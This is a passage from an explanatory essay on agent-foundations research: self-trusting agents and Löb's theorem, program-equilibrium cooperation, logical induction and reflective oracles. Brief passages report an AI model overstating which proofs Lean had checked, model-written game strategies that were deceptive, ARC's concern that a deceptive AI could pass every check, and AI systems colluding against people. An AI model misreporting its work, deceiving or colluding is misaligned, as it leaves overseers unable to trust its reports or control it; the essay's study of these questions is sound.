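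Their method constructs a model of HOL inside HOL4, meaning a collection of objects in which all of HOL's axioms and rules hold. Anything provable in HOL is true in this model. But φ might mean something different there, since a number or a function inside the model is only an encoding of the real one. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore wrote a procedure that proves that a given statement means the same thing inside and outside the model. It also handles functions and types that users define.

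HOL cannot prove that such a model exists, so the construction assumes a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that ordinary set theory cannot prove it exists. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Kumar had already shown how to get a model of HOL from a model of set theory. The new paper got the model of set theory from a simpler axiom. In effect, HOL with the extra axiom justifies trusting HOL without it, as T₁ does for T₀. Assuming an infinite series of large cardinals also made it possible to implement a relative of parametric polymorphism.

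Other specialists accepted the work for publication at a 2015 conference on interactive theorem proving. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which was considering a grant to MIRI, asked outside academics to review several of MIRI's papers. It compared the reviewed work as a whole to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, which is weak evidence about the quality of this particular paper.

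The HOL work is partly useful as a step towards self-trusting agents. It shows that the first level of a hierarchy of proof systems can be built and checked by machine, but not how to avoid needing the hierarchy. It may be more useful to people who verify proof checkers. The code, *hol-reflection*, builds on CakeML, a verified version of the programming language that Milner invented for LCF.

### Tiling without proofs

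Löb's theorem is about proof, but most decisions don't require it. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he did not show that such agents would trust themselves. Demski and colleagues examine whether agents would trust themselves if they maximize expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes.

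Some such agents would want to rewrite themselves even without Löb's theorem. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After seeing heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that follows a standard decision theory would refuse. Before the flip, that agent would therefore want to change its own decision rule. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this problem because it takes whatever action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

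In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent starts by choosing a policy that covers every situation it might face. Demski and colleagues assume the world is "fair", meaning results depend only on how an agent behaves, not on how it is built. The agent then gains no more by rewiring itself to act a certain way tomorrow than by acting that way tomorrow, so it has no reason to modify itself. They find this proof unsatisfying because an agent that has already chosen everything has no later decisions to trust.

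An older version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. This is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for one of each. If it thinks the chance that it presses red the other time is more than two-thirds, red looks better now. An agent that keeps choosing red for this reason would gain by rewriting itself, so any tiling theorem has to exclude such cases.

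The main theorem of Demski and colleagues does this, and shows that UDT 1.0 then never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent does not need to know which actions it will take later, only that it will choose them by the same rule. This respects the Vingean principle better than the first proof does, but it requires two strong assumptions: that a self-modification can change only one later choice, and that the agent knows how valuable its best later action will be before it knows which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it nearly violates the principle.

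An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken that last assumption. Its first step is easy to check. The original proof uses the assumption only once, so if the agent's estimate is off by a small amount, self-modification can look better by at most that amount. The rest argues that a learning agent's errors shrink to zero on average, but this needs further assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations are related.

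Demski's second paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the idea that self-modifications are a special kind of action that always works. Instead, any action has some probability of disrupting the agent's reasoning. In the *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), Demski calls this "an incremental improvement". According to the *Abram Demski* page from MATS, a research training program, the longer-term aim is to move from agents that trust themselves to the question of when people can justifiably trust AI.

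In 2026 Demski and Anson Berns began to model that question with two logical inductors, idealized reasoners that improve their probabilities for mathematical statements over time. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other progress in AI. In *What comes with cheap math?* (2026), Demski reports doing most of this work with Claude Opus 4.8, which also wrote proofs in Lean. Demski had not yet read the Lean proofs or the formal statements of the theorems, and had several times found large gaps between what Claude claimed and what Lean had checked. Even a correct Lean proof would not show that the model describes real trust, and Demski lists some ways it doesn't yet, such as ignoring self-fulfilling predictions.

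So the newer work also has partial value. It replaces a requirement that Löb's theorem makes impossible with ones that are possible but unrealistic. Demski and colleagues think a realistic theorem would have to deal with logical uncertainty, and they describe their own results as sketches.

### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem can also give an agent a proof that it would not otherwise have. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two computer programs that can read each other's source code, each program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies would then cooperate, but an extra space in one program's code would make both defect.

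In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues, including Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff and Yudkowsky, studied a program called FairBot that does better. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It is not obvious what happens when FairBot plays against itself. Each copy seems to be waiting for the other, and mutual defection looks just as stable as mutual cooperation. But let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot":

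1. By FairBot's rule, if P is provable, then FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. So the system proves "if □P, then P".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
4. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The same statement that blocked the cautious agent is now true because of FairBot's rule. The two programs do not have to be identical. Suppose A and B are differently written FairBots, and let P be "A and B both cooperate". If P is provable, then A can prove that B cooperates and B can prove that A does, so both cooperate. Löb's theorem again gives P.

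If FairBot's formal system proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it. But it also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though defecting would gain it more. Before cooperating, Bárász and colleagues' PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate. For the second proof, PrudentBot needs a stronger system that assumes the original one is consistent. Without that assumption, it could not prove that FairBot defects against anyone, because an inconsistent system would prove that every opponent cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate with all of them.

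FairBot as described searches through infinitely many proofs, so it never gives an answer if no proof exists. Critch (2016) therefore proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that give up after proofs of a certain length. The original argument allows proofs of any length, so its steps might not fit within the limit. Critch considers a family of statements, one for each limit k. Writing out k takes only about as many symbols as it has digits, so a general proof about every k gives a proof for each large enough k whose length is much less than k. Two FairBots with large enough limits therefore find the proof and cooperate. As Critch notes, this cooperation doesn't depend on how each opponent is written, so it is much more robust than checking for identical code.

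The search is still impractical. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ strings of length 100, and a proof about a real program would be far longer. A program with a good method for finding proofs would not have to try every string, but Critch's theorem does not provide such a method.

Language models can now read code well enough to play such games without searching for proofs. In 2025 Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had models write programs to play on their behalf, with access to their opponents' programs. Some strategies were cooperative, some just maximized their own payoff, and some were deceptive. Games between agents that can read each other's code are therefore no longer purely hypothetical. But these tests are not evidence for cooperation by Löb's theorem, because a model that reads a program and predicts it will cooperate has not proved that it will, and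 may be wrong.

The researchers discovered cooperation by proof, which lets strangers trust each other, while looking for ways an agent could trust its successor. It adds to game theory, but it could help or harm safety, since AI systems that can reliably cooperate with each other could also cooperate against people.

### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

In 2013 Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on machine learning and program verification, argued online with Christiano and Fallenstein about whether any of this was worth studying. Steinhardt was doubtful because people predict their own behavior reasonably well without solving Löb's problem, and nobody had explained why an AI could not do the same. He also said that undecidability rarely causes trouble in practice, since engineers prove facts about programs all the time even though no method works for every program.

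Steinhardt also sketched an alternative for an AI considering whether to replace the part of its code that chooses actions. The AI could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every move from one group to another that the new code might make. It could then check in finitely many steps whether any series of moves leads to a bad group. The AI would have to reject some safe changes that are hard to verify, but it could choose changes that are easy to verify. Similar methods had worked well on fairly complex systems.

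Christiano agreed that MIRI had oversold some results, including his own work on assigning probabilities to statements about truth. But there was still no formal account of reasoning like "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", even though people seem to reason that way. He thought such reasoning was worth understanding whether or not self-prediction is hard in practice.

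Fallenstein replied that the obstacle has nothing to do with undecidability. MIRI's work had started with requiring a safety proof for every change. Steinhardt believed that an AI with this rule would be safe, because any change proved safe is safe. The AI needs the same reasoning to approve its successors, but Löb's theorem prevents it from reasoning this way. Checking each design in detail would not be enough either, because the first AI might build a second, and so on up to a millionth, whose design neither the first AI nor any person could understand. They could trust the millionth only on general grounds, such as that each AI in the series approves only safe successors.

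Fallenstein is right that a solver able to verify every program anyone cares about would still not prove that its own system is sound. But this only matters if an AI has to prove that its successors will be safe in every respect. Another participant in the discussion asked about an AI replacing a slow sorting method with a faster one. It can prove that the two methods always give the same output, so the new version is safe if the old one was. Like a relative consistency proof, this proof avoids the obstacle by proving less. The approach stops working when the successor is supposed to make better decisions than the original, which is the case Fallenstein cared about.

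Steinhardt found the argument too abstract to be persuasive, and could think only of concrete cases that pointed the other way. Fallenstein answered that toy models do run into the obstacle, and that nobody could give a realistic example because nobody knew how to write down a general AI. They agreed that they differed over reliability. Fallenstein accepted that ordinary human reasoning is not subject to Löb's theorem, but thought it too unreliable for an AI that makes billions of changes to itself, since even a tiny chance of error in each would add up. Steinhardt expected that some form of reasoning closer to the human kind would be reliable enough.

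Later work on tiling supports Steinhardt on the choice of method. Demski and colleagues still study trust between an agent and its successors, but their agents weigh probabilities instead of waiting for proofs. But Fallenstein's worry about long chains of successors does not depend on proofs. If each of a million changes independently has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting an agent's goals, the goals have only about a 37% chance of surviving them all.

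## Logical uncertainty: probabilities for unproved mathematical statements

An agent that weighs probabilities instead of waiting for proofs needs probabilities for mathematical statements as well as for events in the world. It may have to guess whether a program will finish in time, or what a copy of itself will decide, before it can run the calculation. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a criterion for assigning such probabilities well and an algorithm that meets it. Their work, done at MIRI, is probably the clearest case of partial value in agent foundations, because it fully solves a severely weakened version of the problem.

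### Why ordinary probability theory does not help

Nobody can calculate the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that people still give each possible digit a probability of about 1/10, although nothing about the digit is random. This seems sensible, but the rules of probability forbid it:

1. If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A.
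2. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because any statement implies a true one.
3. So someone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7.
4. If the digit is not a 7, a similar argument makes them certain that it isn't.

The rules therefore allow only 0 or 1, and a reasoner has to work out the digit to know which. Probability theory suits uncertainty about things that could have turned out differently and that thinking cannot reveal, such as how a coin tossed out of sight landed. The digits of π could not have been different, and a reasoner could work them out by thought alone.

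The usual defense of these rules has the same problem. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone who breaks the rules will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But someone who gives each digit a 10% chance will also accept losing bets from a bookie who has calculated the digit. In 1990 Ellery Eells noted that the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the bettor does not. By this standard, rational people would have to know every consequence of what they know.

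### Earlier attempts

In 1964 Haim Gaifman studied probabilities that fully respect logic. In Yuan's version, logical truths have probability 1, equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and the probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A and not-B". Probabilities that meet these conditions, and give the axioms probability 1, always correspond to choosing at random among the structures in which the axioms hold. A statement that the axioms leave open, such as Gödel's sentence G, can have a probability between 0 and 1 because it is true in some of these structures and false in others. But every theorem is true in all of them, so it has probability 1 even if nobody has found a proof. Gaifman's conditions describe what a reasoner should believe after thinking forever, but they don't help it decide what to believe before that.

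Ian Hacking tried to relax the rules in 1967. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, he required B to be at least as probable as A only once the reasoner had proved that A implies B. A reasoner can then be uncertain about a digit of π. But the proposal leaves open which probabilities the reasoner should assign before finding a proof, and what to do after coming to strongly suspect that A implies B.

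MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes two requirements for a better answer. A reasoner should respect logical relations before proving them. For example, its probabilities for "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" should add up to at most 1, even if the program takes too long to run. A reasoner should also match observed frequencies. If about a tenth of the known digits of π are 7s, it should assign a probability of about 10% to an unknown digit being a 7.

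A team led by Scott Garrabrant found a separate method for each demand. The method for logical relations built on earlier attempts to unify logic and probability, and the method for frequencies came from machine learning. Frequencies are difficult because results arrive late. A forecaster may have to make a thousand predictions before learning whether the first was right, and if they all depend on the same unknown fact, they will all be right or wrong together. The frequency method therefore judges forecasters only on predictions spaced far enough apart that each result arrives before the next prediction. Neither method helped with the other demand, and MIRI reported that the two seemed hard to reconcile.

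### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues met both demands by treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The market works as follows:

- Each day, a theorem prover adds to a finite list of theorems. On day n, for instance, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
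- Each day, every sentence has a price, and traders can buy or sell shares at that price.
- A trader is a rule for deciding what to buy and sell each day, given all the prices so far. Traders are efficiently computable if a computer can work out their strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- A world is a way of making every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem on that day's list true.

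A trader exploits the market if the value of the trader's cash and shares, over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is:

- No efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

A market that meets this criterion is called a logical inductor. The criterion includes the lower limit because a gambler who doubles the stake after every loss will eventually come out ahead against any odds, but only by risking unlimited losses. The restriction to efficient traders rules out Eells's bookie. A trader with unlimited time could calculate each digit of π before betting on it, and would beat any reasoner who couldn't.

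Suppose that every day a share of a sentence A costs 30 cents and a share of its negation costs 50 cents. A trader who buys one of each pays 80 cents. In every plausible world exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains 20 cents a day. After n days the gain is $0.20 × n, which has no upper limit, so this market is not a logical inductor. The trader can do this without knowing what A means, even if no one ever proves A or its negation.

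This trader can adapt to other prices. If A costs p and its negation costs q, the trader buys 1 − p − q shares of each, or sells shares if this number is negative. The daily profit is then (1 − p − q)², which is never negative. At prices of 0.3 and 0.5 it is 4 cents. In a logical inductor these profits must add up to a finite amount, so p + q has to approach 1. But the sum can stay far from 1 for a long time. If the prices stay at 0.3 and 0.5 for 1,000 days and then become correct, the trader makes only $40 in total, which does not count as exploiting the market.

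### How the algorithm finds prices

A logical inductor also has to set prices for sentences about its own prices, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy, but at 50 cents or more it is false and they should sell. If traders could switch suddenly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader who switches from buying to selling as the price rises does neither at some price in between.

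The algorithm plays a market maker against a "trading firm" that combines every efficiently computable trader. The firm gives each trader a range of budgets and stops it from losing more than its budget. It gives less weight to larger budgets and to traders further down its list, so the firm can never lose more than $2 in total. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm could too.

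Each day, the market maker looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Suitable prices can be found by considering a continuous adjustment that raises the price of every sentence the firm would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that already cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world.

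The market maker approximates these prices by trying one list of fractions after another until the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. These amounts add up to less than $1 however long trading continues, so the firm does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficiently computable trader does.

### The main theorems

Most proofs about logical inductors resemble the example with A and its negation: if the prices lacked some good property, an efficient trader could make unlimited money from the mistake. The main results include:

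- The price of every sentence approaches a limit. Otherwise a trader could keep buying when the price is low and selling when it is high.
- These limits meet Gaifman's conditions, so the price of every theorem approaches $1.
- If a computer can efficiently write out a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are.
- Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes very long to run. On day n, the prices of the three possible outputs for input n come to add up to $1, even if nobody can run the program on n until much later.
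- Consider a series of digits of π that no efficient method can predict better than by guessing. The price of "the nth of these digits is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents.
- If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price approaches a limit strictly between 0 and $1.

The results about the slow program and the digits of π satisfy the two requirements that MIRI had previously met only separately. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the result about series of theorems to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proving them. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could believe the next one long before he could prove it.

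To see why the last result holds, suppose the price of a sentence that the axioms cannot refute fell towards zero. A trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on, without spending more than $1. There is always a plausible world in which the sentence is true, and in that world the trader's shares would eventually be worth more than any given amount. The requirement goes back at least to Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

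These theorems also apply to the question Hilbert wanted to settle, whether arithmetic is consistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so a logical inductor based on it never becomes certain of that consistency. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's price on day n for "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as n increases. Each of these statements is a theorem, much like the statements in Artemov's series, and the inductor comes to price the next one highly because the earlier ones turned out true. This resembles the confidence that working mathematicians have in arithmetic. It would not have satisfied Hilbert, because someone who doubts arithmetic can also doubt a track record.

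### Trust in its own future beliefs

A logical inductor becomes accurate about its own current prices, even when a sentence refers to itself. If the sentence for day n is "this sentence's price on day n is below 80 cents", the price approaches 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can profit by guessing whether it is above or below.

Its price for a sentence today also approaches its own estimate of what the price will be on a later day. So, after enough time, it does not keep thinking that a sentence is unlikely while expecting to find it likely tomorrow. The self-trust theorem goes further. Roughly, it states that for any probability p:

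- P_now(A, given that P_later(A) is above p) is at least about p.

Suppose a logical inductor currently gives A a low probability. Conditional on later giving A a probability above 95%, it now gives A a probability of at least about 95%. It treats the later probability as based on good reasons. Löb's theorem prevents a formal system from trusting its own proofs in the corresponding way.

A reasoner that defers to its later prices can't use an exact threshold. Let A be the sentence "my later price for this sentence will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, A is false, so a reasoner that assumed such a price and still gave A a probability of 50% would be making a mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by blurring the threshold, so that a later price just above it counts only partly. A logical inductor can then trust its later self in general and still expect it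 to be wrong about some paradoxical sentences.

This is less than what the cautious agent needed in the successor problem. The theorem is about one reasoner's opinions at different times, and a logical inductor takes no actions, whereas an agent that builds a successor has to trust the actions of something designed differently.

### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantees hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone sets all its prices on day 23 to zero or replaces its prices for the first billion days with nonsense. So no finite record of a reasoner's beliefs, however foolish, could show that the reasoner violates the criterion.

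It is also impossible to calculate in general how long the prices take to become accurate. Suppose someone could calculate, for any sentence A and any small margin, a day after which the price of A must stay within that margin of $1 if A is a theorem. They could then search for a proof of A and watch its price at the same time. If A is a theorem, the search will find a proof. If it isn't, the price approaches a limit below $1, so with a small enough margin, the price will be outside the margin on some day after the calculated one, which shows that A is not a theorem. This procedure would mechanically decide what is provable, which Church and Turing showed no method can do.

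The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To test one set of prices, it checks the firm's gains under every combination of truth values for the sentences the firm trades in. Just 100 unrelated sentences have more than 10³⁰ combinations, and the algorithm may have to test a vast number of price sets. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use".

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from reasoning about logic, and prove that logical inductors have 12 of them. One of the missing properties is the ability to decide which questions are worth thinking about. Another, proposed by Gaifman, is that a reasoner who has seen every instance of a general law should become certain of the law. The example of consistency shows that logical inductors lack this property, but they note that no computable method could have it while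 also being logically consistent in the limit.

It is also hard to see why the algorithm arrives at a given price. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the way it updates its beliefs "is not very transparent". This is awkward for agent foundations researchers, who wanted to know exactly why a system should be expected to work.

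The philosopher David Corfield, commenting on Yuan's article, thought the theory missed the most interesting part of mathematical judgment, which is that mathematicians often rely on analogies. He quoted John Morgan's recollection that experts had been divided over the Poincaré conjecture until William Thurston placed it within a broader conjecture. Evidence for the broader conjecture then convinced most of them that Poincaré's was true too, even though that evidence had no direct bearing on Poincaré's.

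Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that a logical inductor will use any analogy that an efficient trader could turn into predictions. For example, if two series of hard statements are usually true or false together, its prices will come to reflect that. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies take the form of two matching lists of statements. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but argued that if mathematicians have some efficient procedure for making good guesses, one of the traders uses it. This is probably true, but the theory covers mathematical insight only by including every efficient method, so it doesn't explain what the mathematicians' procedure is.

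### Whether the criterion matters more than the algorithm

Defenders of logical induction can accept that the algorithm is useless in practice. The essay *My take on agent foundations* argues that the criterion is the important part, and that the algorithm only shows that something can meet it. On this view, nobody should expect to build an AI system with a logical induction module. A well-designed system might meet the criterion in a completely different way, perhaps with neural networks that nobody can interpret.

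Proving that the criterion can be met was worthwhile because a list of reasonable demands may be impossible to satisfy, as Sawin and Demski had shown. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm only to be computable and to avoid exploitation by efficient traders, and ten other demands followed from those two. This suggests that the criterion captures something real about good reasoning and is more than a convenient definition.

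The essay is less convincing when it suggests using the criterion to check real systems. It says that a reasoner meets the criterion exactly when it avoids getting stuck in a mistake forever. But people who build AI systems care about mistakes that last a year, and the criterion allows a mistake to last any finite time. A system could therefore meet the criterion and still be useless for as long as anyone runs it. A system could also fail the criterion because of a mistake that begins only after a trillion years of excellent performance.

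In a comment on the essay, another defender said that checking systems was never the main purpose. The commenter compared AI researchers to people trying to build a space rocket before anyone had developed calculus or orbital mechanics. The rocket builders might eventually succeed by trial and error, but they would be much more likely to succeed on the first attempt if they understood what they were doing.

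This is a better defense, but logical induction still falls far short of orbital mechanics, which engineers can use to calculate where a rocket will be at a given time. It also gives less guidance than Shannon's ideal method for chess, which defines the best moves in every position. The logical induction criterion does not define the right probability for any sentence on any day, and two logical inductors can forever assign different probabilities to a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

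Garrabrant and colleagues prefer a comparison with Solomonoff's predictor, which nobody can run either. It consults many experts, rewards the accurate ones and penalizes complexity, an approach now common in statistics and machine learning. The researchers hope that logical induction will lead to similar practical methods. But the resemblance does not show that existing practical methods came from Solomonoff's predictor.

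### Who has taken up the idea

Logical induction has most clearly influenced decision theory. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, extends its approach from beliefs to choices and cites it as a predecessor. The paper studies agents that repeatedly choose between options, including bets on distant digits of π. Roughly, a rational agent as the paper defines it keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about what to do, and follows the ones that yield the predicted rewards. Demski had already worked with Garrabrant on MIRI's method for respecting logical relations, so in this case the idea spread mainly through people who were already close to it.

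The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, works on a related problem. It wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic by analyzing the system's internal workings, without waiting for an example. In an overview of this work, an ARC researcher describes subjective probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power, who can bet on logical facts, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is even, as well as empirical ones. This sounds much like logical induction, but according to the overview, ARC's current approach grew out of heuristic estimation, which makes simplifying assumptions, such as that two quantities are unrelated, and revises them when someone points out a reason to.

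The two methods also treat evidence very differently. Suppose we want to estimate what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, and 600 of the first 1,000 we check do. If we treat those 1,000 as a fair sample, we estimate 60%. An estimator of the kind ARC describes starts by assuming that each number has a 50% chance, independently of the others. It corrects only for the 1,000 numbers it has checked, out of about a billion, so its estimate stays very close to 50%.

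ARC avoids generalizing from examples because a deceptive AI system might behave well in every case that anyone has checked, whereas a logical inductor learns from track records. The two approaches address similar problems, but the documented influence is from Christiano to logical induction, since Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2014 paper of his among the earlier attempts to relax the rules of probability.

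Consistency checks for language models look even more like logical induction. In 2024 Daniel Paleka and colleagues described a way to evaluate AI forecasters before the outcomes are known. They ask a model several logically related questions and calculate how much a trader could earn from contradictions between its answers. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell both bets for a total of $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with more consistent answers tended to be more accurate.

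The calculation is the same as in the example with A and its negation. But Ramsey and de Finetti's Dutch book argument is enough to suggest such a test, so the resemblance alone is not evidence that the test draws on logical induction. The test can also detect faults in a finite set of answers as soon as a model gives them, which the logical induction criterion cannot do.

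## Reflection: reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner

An agent that fully trusts its own proofs may still be unable to predict the world, because it is part of that world. An investor's forecast of a share price can move the price, and a driver choosing a route has to predict other drivers who are also trying to avoid traffic. Both need accurate beliefs about a system that includes themselves or others as capable as they are. Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, but the classic obstacle to accurate self-description is Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem about truth.

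### Truth and near-truth

Suppose a language has a predicate True that applies to the codes of its own sentences, and that for every sentence φ:

- φ if and only if True('φ').

Suppose a language that includes basic arithmetic could define truth for its own sentences, so that every sentence S is equivalent to True('S'). Gödel's method gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "not True('L')". But L is also equivalent to True('L'), which is a contradiction. So no consistent language of this kind can define truth for its own sentences, which is Tarski's theorem. A stronger language can define truth for a weaker one, but not for itself. A reasoner limited in this way could describe only reasoners weaker than itself.

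In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász replaced truth with probability. Their language has a symbol P for the probabilities that the system itself assigns, so its sentences can mention those probabilities. The system has to satisfy a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

- If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

A system that gives φ a probability of 70% must therefore be certain that this probability is between 69% and 71%, between 69.9% and 70.1%, and so on for every margin. It does not have to be certain that the probability is exactly 70%. This small allowance is enough to deal with paradoxical sentences. Let L now be equivalent to "P('L') < 0.5":

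1. Suppose P(L) is below 0.5. Then the system is certain that it is below 0.5, so it is certain of L, and P(L) = 1. This is a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(L) is above 0.5. Then the system is certain that L is false, and P(L) = 0. This is also a contradiction.
3. So P(L) is exactly 0.5. The system is certain that P('L') is extremely close to 0.5, but it gives equal probability to "just below 0.5" and "0.5 or just above".

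A logical inductor's prices for similar sentences behave much the same way, but only in the limit.

The four researchers used a fixed-point argument to prove that such a system exists. For any assignment of probabilities Q that respects logic, there is another that describes Q correctly, in the sense that whenever Q(φ) is between a and b, the second assignment gives probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') is between a and b. Because P does not appear in the original axioms, it can stand for Q. The remaining problem is to find an assignment that correctly describes itself.

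Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to cases where each input has a whole set of permitted outputs. It applies here if two conditions hold. First, averaging two correct descriptions of Q must give another correct description. This holds because both are certain of the same things. Second, if a series of assignments approaches Q, and their descriptions approach some limit, that limit must correctly describe Q. This would fail if descriptions had to be exact. Suppose the nth assignment gives φ a probability of 0.5 + 1/n, and its description is certain of exactly that value. In the limit, φ has a probability of 0.5, but the limiting description is certain that P('φ') is slightly above 0.5. The reflection principle allows this error, so the second condition holds and the theorem applies.

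MIRI, in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. That is fair, since the theorem still holds and the system only comes arbitrarily close to what the theorem forbids. But the proof gives no way to calculate the probabilities. The system also cannot be certain that it obeys its own reflection principle, even though it does, much as a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "P('L') < 1". By the reasoning in step 1, P(L) = 1, so the system is certain that P('L') is below 1. If it were also certain that its probabilities obey the reflection principle and treat equivalent sentences equally, it would conclude that P('L') = 1, which is a contradiction.

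### Reflective oracles

The same problem arises for agents that have to predict each other. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each runs the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. They also couldn't both predict correctly by any other method, because whichever was going to lose would switch its choice.

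Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solved this problem by giving programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. An oracle for the halting problem can predict ordinary programs, but it cannot in general predict programs that use the oracle. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. Each question names a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For programs that always finish and output 0 or 1, the rules are:

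- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The obvious test is a program that asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. It outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x:

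1. If 1 − x is greater than 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes. Then x = 1 and 1 − x = 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If 1 − x is less than 1/2, the oracle must always answer no. Then x = 0 and 1 − x = 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So x is exactly 1/2. The program outputs 1 half the time, and in that case the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

If a program asks the same question and then does what the oracle predicts, "always yes", "always no" and a fair coin toss are all consistent answers, so there are many different reflective oracles. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that at least one exists by applying a version of Kakutani's theorem to the combined list of all the oracle's answers and all the programs' output probabilities.

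An agent can choose between two actions by asking the oracle one question. Let u₀ and u₁ be the average payoffs of actions 0 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that simulates the world with each action and outputs 1 with probability (1 + u₁ − u₀)/2. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, which is true exactly when action 1 is better. The simulated world can contain other agents of the same kind, and the simulation still always finishes because each of them also asks only one question.

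In matching pennies, this forces both players to choose heads exactly half the time. If the second player chose heads more often, the oracle's answers would lead the first player to choose heads every time. The second would then always choose tails, contradicting the assumption. Fallenstein and colleagues proved more generally that such agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. Game theory normally starts from a list of players, but here the players are ordinary parts of the world, no more special than "rocks or clouds".

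### The grain of truth

These agents have a complete model of the world, including each other's programs, but real agents have to learn what others will do. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players, who start with probabilities for each other's strategies and update them as they play. They proved that if such players repeat a game forever, their play comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, provided each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

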